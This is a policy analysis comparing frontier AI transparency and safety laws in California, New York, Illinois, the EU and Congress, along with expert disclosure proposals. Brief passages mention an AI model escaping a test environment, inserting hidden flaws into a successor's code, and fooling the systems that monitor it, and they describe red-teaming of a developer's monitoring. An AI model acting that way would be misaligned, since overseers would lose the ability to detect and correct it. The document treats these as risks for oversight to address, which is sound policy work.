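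The committee added independent audits in July, and legislators dropped them just as quickly, in September. The audits would have begun in 2030, because the committee thought the young market for AI auditors needed about four years to grow. Each year, an auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. The developer would have kept the full report, and the attorney general would have received a summary. This was a duty to act, since the developer would have had to hire the auditor and open its files, but it would not have let the auditor replace the developer's safety plan with a better one.

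| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law | Kind of duty reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | State whether it exists | No question | Telling |
| Content of the safety plan | "Specific detail", including the action to take at each danger threshold | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | Telling and planning |
| Report with a new model | Results of assessments, reasons for release, and limits placed on outside testers | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside involvement | Telling |
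| A model first reaches a danger threshold | Report it to the attorney general | No incident report | Telling |
| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report only if it leads to death or injury | Telling |
| Assessments of internal use | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to the state | Telling |
| Outside audit of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None | Acting |

Most of these cuts removed requirements to disclose information rather than requirements to act. The enacted law kept the duty to comply with the framework, which is its main restriction on how developers manage risk. The July version of SB 53 was already mostly a disclosure law, and the enacted version requires less disclosure, so it is hard to argue that legislators were turning a regulatory bill into a disclosure law.

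The trade groups' letter suggests why. The groups welcomed the cut in detail and warned that, without strong safeguards, criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the confidential filings. That risk is a good reason to keep some security details secret, but it is a weak reason not to ask whether a developer can turn its model off.

Cutting the detail also weakened the duty to act, even though the words "comply with" stayed. Under the July version, a developer would have had to write down what it would do when a model reached each danger threshold, and then do it. A general description of an approach is much easier to comply with.

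Legislators also took rule-making power away from officials. The July version of the bill had the attorney general redefining "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a legal commentary, cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a threshold meant for frontier models will cover many that are well behind the frontier unless legislators vote to raise the threshold.

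One September change made the law stricter by removing a grace period. The July version gave developers 30 days to correct minor violations committed unknowingly, and the trade groups had asked for 60.

### New York's supervising office

The committee's July analysis described New York's RAISE Act as requiring independent audits and called this arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. The final act contains no audit requirement. The version the legislature passed carried penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

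New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. To meet that deadline, a company needs staff who can recognise an incident and get a report approved over a weekend. The deadline therefore affects how the company organises itself, but it doesn't determine what the company does about the incident. The trade groups' complaint that companies won't know all the facts is stronger here, and the obvious answer is a short first report followed by corrections.

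Large developers must also register with a supervising office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration is a disclosure requirement as long as the office has to accept any complete and truthful form. If officials could refuse a developer because they disliked its safety framework, registration would become a licence.

The office's power to make rules could matter more than either of these duties. California's legislature considered giving officials a limited version of this power but decided against it. In New York, a rule setting minimum contents for a safety framework, such as a compulsory test before release, would move the state towards substantive regulation without another major vote in the legislature.

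Putting the office in a financial regulator may also make it easier for states to share reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that states could securely exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let more officials read the reports without requiring developers to write anything new.

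### Illinois's auditors

Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It largely follows the California model but adds a stronger version of the audit requirement that California dropped. From January 1, 2028, two years earlier than California had planned, large developers must undergo an independent third-party audit every year. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary in National Law Review, developers will publish redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits.

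How prescriptive the audit requirement turns out to be depends on what the auditors examine. Dunne describes audits of "safety practices", and the law firm uses similar words in its introduction, but in its list of duties it describes audits of compliance with the developer's own framework. Auditors who review safety practices more broadly could find the framework itself inadequate, and would then be setting safety standards.

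Even a compliance audit could change how companies write their frameworks, because auditors can hardly check a vague promise and may press for precise ones. Developers' lawyers have an incentive to keep the promises vague, and it is hard to predict which side will win.

Illinois also requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and to state each year who owns them and whom to contact. The annual statement requirement and the ban on false statements take effect in 2027, a year before the requirements for safety frameworks and audits.

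OpenAI endorsed the bill and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". Its support suggests that it considers yearly audits tolerable, and may also reflect a wish for common rules across the country. Mondaq notes that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so a company that serves all three will need to meet New York's and Illinois's reporting deadlines and Illinois's audit requirement, wherever it is based. CSIS finds the same focus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

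### California and Colorado in 2026

In September 2026 California dealt with AI auditors and certifiers in SB 813 and AB 1405. In their 2025 forms, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither version required developers to hire an auditor. Under that design, most of the new duties fall on the auditors and certifiers, and a developer takes on obligations only if it seeks certification or another law requires an audit. Both bills address the shortage of qualified auditors that led the committee to postpone audits until 2030.

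Newsom went much further on November 18, 2026, when he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency authority for the state to shut AI down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). These are substantive rules. Just over two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement. A later draft included a question about shutdown, and the law he signed did not mention it.

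That history gives some support to people who fear that disclosure laws lead to prescriptive ones. But Newsom openly asked for new powers, which legislators can refuse. No official claimed that SB 53 already granted them.

Colorado moved in the opposite direction with a broader law. Its AI Act of 2024 covered systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, not frontier models as such. It required risk management programmes and impact assessments, and included protections against algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, before those duties had taken full effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which replaced them. According to the newsletter article *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026), the new law relies on disclosure, a right to have a human review important decisions, and enforcement by the attorney general. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

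Human review still requires action, since a company must find a person to reconsider the decision. Most of the other duties shifted from planning and acting towards disclosure. Colorado is only one case, and its law concerns different harms, but it shows that legislators can replace management duties with disclosure duties, as well as the other way round.

### How accurate the label is

The table compares the three frontier laws by the kind of duty they impose.

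| Clause | Kind of duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Telling | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Telling | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, from 2028 |
| Register or file company details | Telling | No | Yes | Every year from 2027 |
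| Write a safety framework | Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Implement the framework | Acting, on terms the company sets | Yes, with fines for not complying | Yes | Yes, with an outside check from 2028 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Acting | Yes | Yes, according to Mondaq | Yes, from 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor | Acting | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Meet a safety level set by the state | Acting | No | No | No |

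The term "transparency law" fits most of SB 53's clauses, but not the one that matters most to a developer's safety staff, which requires them to do what the company's framework says. A better description would be a disclosure law with enforceable promises. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three laws, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. Bailey also credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments, but that benefit comes from the duty to comply, which goes beyond transparency.

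The label fits New York's law about as well for now, but it could become misleading if the supervising office used its rules to decide what a good framework contains. Apart from the right to human review, the label fits Colorado's new law better than it fit the previous one.

Illinois's law is the hardest to call a transparency mandate, because a company that tells the truth about everything still breaks the law if it doesn't hire an auditor. But the audit is mainly meant to check whether the company's statements are true, and Illinois, like California and New York, lets developers decide how safe their models must be.

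## The text of the European code and the federal bills: disclosure joined to audits and powers to intervene

Unlike the three state laws, European law gives officials a say in how safe a model must be, and the leading bill in Congress would too. Both also include disclosure duties, and officials could use the information to restrict or suspend a model.

### What European law asks about every model

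The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Any company that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties, such as testing and incident reporting, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

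The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Companies that sign can cite the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this by different means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code's transparency chapter includes a form for recording a model's size and architecture, its release date and permitted uses, where the training data came from, and how much computing and energy the training took. Any truthful figure is lawful, and a developer that never measured its energy use may estimate it from the amount of computing. Filling in the form takes some bookkeeping, but the form dictates little about how the company builds models. Most of the information is not made public. Business customers receive part of it, and the AI Office, the Commission department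 that supervises these models, sees the rest only if it asks.

The training summary is public and follows a Commission template. Larger developers must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they collected content from, ranked by the amount taken. They have to count their data this way even if they have no other use for the count. The list shows whether a newspaper's website was a major source but not whether the developer used a particular novelist's book, so Shen and colleagues' specification gap remains.

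### Where the code sets a level of care

The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its signatories commit to adopt and implement a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company that only matches its competitors could fall short. California requires developers to disclose how they approach each risk. Under the European wording, it also matters whether the approach is good enough, which can change as research advances.

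| Commitment | Kind of duty | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the documentation form | Information | How to build and train the model |
| Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | Information | Whether to change the model, as far as this commitment goes |
| Send the AI Office a report on each model | Information, including a justification for release | How to make the case |
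| Adopt and follow a state-of-the-art framework | Level of care | Which methods meet the standard |
| Test models, normally with outside evaluators as well | Action | Many details of the tests |
| Protect unreleased weights from insiders and non-state attackers | Level of care | Which security measures to use |
| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Level of care | The criteria for "acceptable", which it must justify |

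The last commitment is management-based regulation, because the company writes its own criteria. But a company could hardly satisfy it by writing that it accepts every risk. The code's requirement for outside testing also goes further than the Act, which, as CSIS notes, does not mandate third-party evaluations. The code excuses a company from this testing if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

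CSIS lists publication of the safety framework among the measures common to American and international rules, but the European version of this duty is weak. The code's signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They send the full framework and the model reports to the AI Office, so European officials may learn more than officials in California do, while the European public learns less than the public there.

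The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

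A fine must be based on a breach of the Act, not of the code alone. A company that departs from the code can still argue that it reduced its risks in another way. Even so, an official with these powers can decide that a company takes too little care even if its description is truthful, which no official in California can do.

### How the federal bill sorts developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build models. Both the federal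 duties and the ban on state regulation would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The sponsors then broke up the 269-page package. On July 23 they introduced its rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which has no expiry date. The bill, whose text Trahan's office published, sorts developers into three tiers. To reach the upper two, a company and its affiliates must pass both a revenue test and a spending test over the previous 36 months.

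| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use |
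| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed body to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

In a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments." This spending test only partly addresses Dean Ball's worry about companies that spend heavily but sell nothing. Such a company would have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but without $50 million in revenue it would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

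### What developers would have to tell

The transparency report closely resembles California's. In both, the part about risk assessments covers only those that a developer conducts under its own framework. A developer in the lowest tier needs no framework, so it can truthfully leave that part empty. The ban on false statements is much narrower than California's, covering only this report and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate.

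The incident duty is much broader than California's. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a model that briefly escapes a test environment would qualify. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

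The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also send this official a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the official accepts. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, whereas California doesn't require anyone to read the equivalent summaries. Developers that redact a published document would have to give the official the full version.

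The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The June draft had the same daily rate, and IAPP's *A view from DC* compared it with the caps in the state laws, which it put at between $1 million and $3 million.

### From checking promises to judging them

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. The bill calls for information on how the developer "carries out" nine activities, including using a third party to assess its risks. This wording presupposes that the developer uses a third party, whereas California's law leaves more room to answer that it doesn't.

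The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks and would have to review them every year. The bill doesn't specify how strict these must be, so they could merely list headings or could require a particular test before release. The section on frameworks doesn't expressly mention the minimum requirements, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that frameworks must conform to them. If so, the Under Secretary could make null answers unlawful without a further vote in Congress.

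Each year, an auditor reports whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor would have to report compliance even if the framework was poor, as long as the company had followed it.

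Very large developers face a much more demanding review by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the organisation judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a performance standard, so a developer could fail it even after publishing everything.

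The standard would be hard to apply because an assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, with no agreed way to estimate either. The verification bodies propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, and the Under Secretary decides whether these are adequate. Private organisations would therefore write much of the standard, and developers might look for the most lenient body. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a body's licence if it approves models that prove unacceptable, unless the body identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

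The bill does not clearly require a developer to carry out the recommended remedies. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verification body then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the opinion within 30 days of the assessment. Regulations must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the Under Secretary could use them to add a duty to act. Without such a rule, the assessment would put pressure on developers mainly through publicity and the threat of an emergency order.

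### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers all three tiers and doesn't depend on a breach of the reporting rules, so a developer that had disclosed every test and followed its framework could still receive an order.

The trigger is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk, much as in California's law, as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today qualifies even if the disaster might be years away. A court might give more weight to the word "imminent", but sponsors who wanted a narrow emergency power could define the term more narrowly.

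The Secretary may begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally receives notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can request a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, but courts can't block a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A federal court in Washington can review a final order once it is issued. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order risks ten years in prison.

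In practice, the power to suspend a model depends heavily on disclosure, because the Secretary has to know that the model is dangerous. A verification body that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire one. For smaller companies, the government would rely on the companies' own reports, tips from the public and other sources. This is the best argument for requiring developers to report incidents, since a report of stolen weights could prompt an official to act even though it may be of little use to a newspaper reader.

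Section 8 would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit responds to a real grievance. On June 12, according to CSIS, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. LawAI, a legal research institute, called for legislation to stop officials from using legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. But officials could probably avoid section 8's limit by citing a different reason, such as competition with China.

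A rival House bill would require government review before release, without waiting for an emergency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, under which the National Security Agency would examine covered models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. They would also have to disclose information about training and safety tests as part of applying for permission to release it. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. President Trump's executive order of June 2 created only a voluntary review and ruled out compulsory licensing.

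### When a reporting duty counts as substantive

Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the most disputed part of these proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some of these laws would be "impliedly preempted". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress can avoid this dispute over authority by passing a statute.

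Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The bill thus treats reporting as a possible substantive obligation, whereas people who defend disclosure laws usually contrast reporting with substantive regulation. A duty to report incidents requires developers to do little besides disclose information, so if disclosure could never be a substantive obligation, the clause would displace almost nothing in that area. According to the July summary from Trahan's office, the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

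The sponsors probably chose the word to keep states out of certain subjects, not to settle how burdensome reporting is. But that choice weakens one defence of the bill, because they can't easily argue that transparency duties are substantive obligations when a state imposes them but leave companies free when Congress does.

The wording could also have effects the sponsors didn't intend. The word "new" might protect state laws already in force, although "enforce" and the summary both suggest otherwise. The three areas cover a state duty to publish a safety framework but, read literally, not a duty to follow one. They also seem to exclude a state law that fixed a safety level or required a shutdown switch. A court could still strike down such a law for conflicting with federal law, but section 9(b) covers disclosure rules more clearly than the conduct rules that developers fear most.

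California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since section 9(b) concerns disclosure by developers, not by their employees. The federal bill has no such protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules. An employee could use the bill's public channel to report a critical safety incident, but the bill wouldn't protect her from dismissal.

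### A floor or a ceiling

Brad Carson, the group's president, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). On November 19 Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that moves towards his position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it replaces the clause with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

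Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and a law may be stricter in one clause and weaker in another. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, but its ban on false statements is stronger. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, a developer would have to follow a mix of federal and Californian rules.

The industry wants to avoid such mixtures. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a consistent standard in all 50 states because differing definitions create uncertainty and smaller businesses bear the heaviest costs. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that Congress should match the strongest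 state protections. Schruers's point about small businesses matters little for the FRONTIER Act, since few of them train models above 10^26 operations. His point about definitions is stronger, because state laws already define reportable incidents differently.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, so she has less need to compromise on preemption. None of the panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

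### Utah's disclosure bill

The White House has opposed even a state bill made mostly of disclosure duties. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, used the same 10^26 threshold and placed its main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish a public safety plan, as well as a child protection plan if they ran large chatbots that minors could foreseeably use, and to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

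On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes these words from The Next Web and gives no reasons for the objection. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but Fiefia withdrew it and it died in the Senate.

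The administration generally argues that state AI rules slow innovation and hamper the United States in competing with China. In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The word "unfixable" suggests that it objected to a state regulating frontier developers at all, since amendments could have shortened the reports or extended the deadline. If so, the letter is poor evidence that disclosure itself is burdensome.

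Fiefia answers that states are acting because Congress has not, and that they can test different approaches for federal lawmakers to build on. But he says the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, leaving states to handle issues such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, Utah would keep his bill's child protection plan, and much of the rest would fall to Congress. He intends to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, and Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits.

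## Expert proposals: what developers should disclose, and to whom

Researchers and developers have published their own lists of what frontier developers should disclose. Some of these lists go further than the laws, particularly on how developers want their models to behave and how they use those models internally.

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047. Weeks after Newsom vetoed the bill, they made a joint proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They argued that the public can't debate AI policy if even many experts don't know what companies are building. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* places them and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio in a growing coalition of experts who favour transparency.

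In June 2025, the governor's panel (Bommasani and colleagues) listed the areas it considered most opaque. In July, Anthropic, which any transparency law for frontier developers would cover, published a two-page outline, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Ball's proposal for a federal law includes a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that companies use internally.

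### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A published safety framework lets legislators compare developers' plans and decide whether to require more. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason for disclosure and adds that a legal duty would stop developers from withdrawing documents they now publish voluntarily. A framework is mostly plans, so it gives attackers little help. Both Anthropic and Ball would publish it with sensitive parts redacted.

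Both would require developers to have a framework. Anthropic would require companies to "develop and follow" one, certify publicly that they comply with it, and name a responsible officer. But the framework would have to cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. It would not have to cover a criminal using a model to attack a hospital's computers.

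Ball's draft requires a developer's framework to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and criteria for stopping training or release. A developer that saw no reason ever to stop would struggle to comply. The framework must also describe "when and how" the developer will use independent assessors, which presupposes that it will use them. The draft requires a developer to describe "whether and how" it can switch off the copies of a model it hosts, so it may truthfully say that it can't. Ball opposes prescriptive rules, but the first two requirements come close to management-based regulation. His section on frameworks doesn't expressly require a developer to follow its framework.

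In their earlier article, Ball and Kokotajlo call for safety cases instead, in which a company explains why a particular model will behave as intended, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. A safety case gives readers more to criticise than a framework does, because it defends a conclusion. The company would have to write the argument, but no regulator would have to approve it, so nobody could block the model's release because the argument was bad.

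### Test results

Readers need test results to decide whether to believe a developer's claim that a model is safe, but a score alone isn't enough. A model that correctly answers only 10 per cent of questions about dangerous biology may know little biology, or its safeguards may have made it refuse to answer. In the second case, someone who bypassed the safeguards could get much better answers.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting such tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts, including some from frontier AI companies. A good report states how many questions the test contained, how the developer graded the answers, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and how human experts performed. It also states what result would have changed the developer's conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the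 results before release. These details matter because companies alter tests. For example, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols to use open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who didn't know about the change would have compared scores from two different tests.

The checklist lets developers explain some omissions instead of filling them. For example, a developer that has no human scores for comparison can explain why they would be inappropriate or impractical. But McCaslin and colleagues judge only how well a company reports a test, so a company could run a poor test and still follow the checklist perfectly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three reports from the spring of 2025.

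Publishing sample questions or detailed answers could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party would then provide a statement for the report, so that outsiders can rely on a check they can't perform themselves.

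Anthropic would require developers to publish test results when they release a model. Ball's draft requires developers to describe how they test for catastrophic risks, but not to report the results for each new model. This omission is surprising in a transparency law, because a reader could learn which biology tests a developer planned to run but never find out how the model did.

Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted earlier warning. Under their proposal in TIME, a developer would tell the public as soon as it observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It would disclose that the capability exists but not how the company achieved it, and the government's AI Safety Institute could withhold the company's name. Hospitals or software companies could then prepare before the model went on sale. Anonymity would offer limited protection, since only a few companies could have built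 such a model. Developers might also look less hard for capabilities they would have to announce.

### Safeguards and security

Businesses deciding whether to rely on a model, and officials deciding whether to intervene, need to know what stops it from causing harm, but an exact description of a filter would help people evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually explain publicly how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, because this reveals few specific weaknesses, but the settings of its monitoring system are better suited to confidential review.

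As an example of such a review, they cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A public summary would probably not have helped him find them. Detailed information about safeguards seems most useful to a few skilled people with permission to test them.

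The same division works for the security of model weights. Bommasani and colleagues want to know whether developers restrict access to the weights and look for insider threats. Governments could use the answers to decide whether companies need help against foreign spies. The panel favours publishing general information, but wants anyone who finds a specific flaw to tell those who can fix it before announcing it more widely. If a company reports that it has no insider threat programme, publishing that answer might invite an attack, so a regulator should receive it first.

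### Model specifications and Ball's two thresholds

A model specification might set out whether a chatbot should discuss suicide with a teenager, or whose instructions it follows when a user and the business running it disagree. Ball and Kokotajlo argue that developers should publish it so that users can tell whether odd behaviour is intended and outsiders can spot problems in the instructions, and because people deserve to know what principles developers train these systems to follow. If a chatbot refuses to criticise a politician, for example, the specification should help readers work out whether the developer intended the refusal.

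Ball's draft would require developers to publish the goals they set for a model, any rules it may never break, its usual behaviour on sensitive topics, and how it ranks conflicting instructions. They would also have to keep earlier versions of these disclosures public and explain the changes. An annex covers children, including measures against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Developers may redact parts to protect trade secrets or public safety, since some of the information could help users find ways around the rules.

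A covered developer can't say that it has no specification, but it can answer "none" to many of the items inside. The draft covers "any and all" parental controls, so a company may write that it has none. It also covers "testing evidence relevant to minors", which leaves less room for that answer because the wording implies that the company has run tests. Hyperdimensional describes the law as making no "normative declarations" about how models should behave. That is right about behaviour, but the annex puts some pressure on companies to test.

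Ball uses different thresholds for the two documents so that no company has to publish one that makes no sense for its kind of business:

- A safety framework is compulsory for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months.
- A model specification is compulsory for a company with an average of at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, if minors might foreseeably use its products. It is also compulsory for any language model designed mainly for children, however few people use it.

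Ball thinks Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users to have to publish a specification but is unlikely to spend enough on research to have to publish a safety framework. Parents may reasonably want to know how its chatbots treat their children, but they would learn little from a plan for halting dangerous training runs. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, spends heavily on research but has no public product whose behaviour it could describe to users. A single threshold would either miss one of these companies or require both documents from each.

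The user threshold is high, at roughly one in every fourteen Americans. A general-use companion chatbot could have 10 million American users, many of them teenagers, without its developer having to provide a specification. The exemption for companies without public products is also less convincing if they use their own models to build more powerful ones, because how those models should behave then matters a great deal, even though no customer will talk to them.

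### Internal use

California and the European code require some reporting about internal use, but don't specify in detail what developers should report. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap. Their paper covers any model that a company uses for "privileged" tasks, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. Unlike most earlier work on the subject, it includes models that the public can also use. A model that inserts a hidden flaw into its successor's code is dangerous whether or not customers have access to it.

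The questions fall into four groups: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it applies, and how it governs their use. One asks whether the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Another asks whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. If a developer can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures:

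- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it applies to internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The answers would help officials judge how much damage an internal failure could do and whether anyone would notice it in time. Companies can give a null answer to most of the questions, for example by truthfully saying that no human reviews the changes. But the last item is an operational metric. Companies would have to count changes, and they could raise the percentage by having experts glance at more of them. Asking how the experts review the code reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The paper suggests that such data may belong in private reports.

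They recommend reporting every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Reports tied to product releases would miss a model that spends six months doing research before anything goes on sale. Because frequent deadlines could encourage hurried reports, they favour varying the depth of each one. If little has changed, a developer can mostly confirm its earlier safety case.

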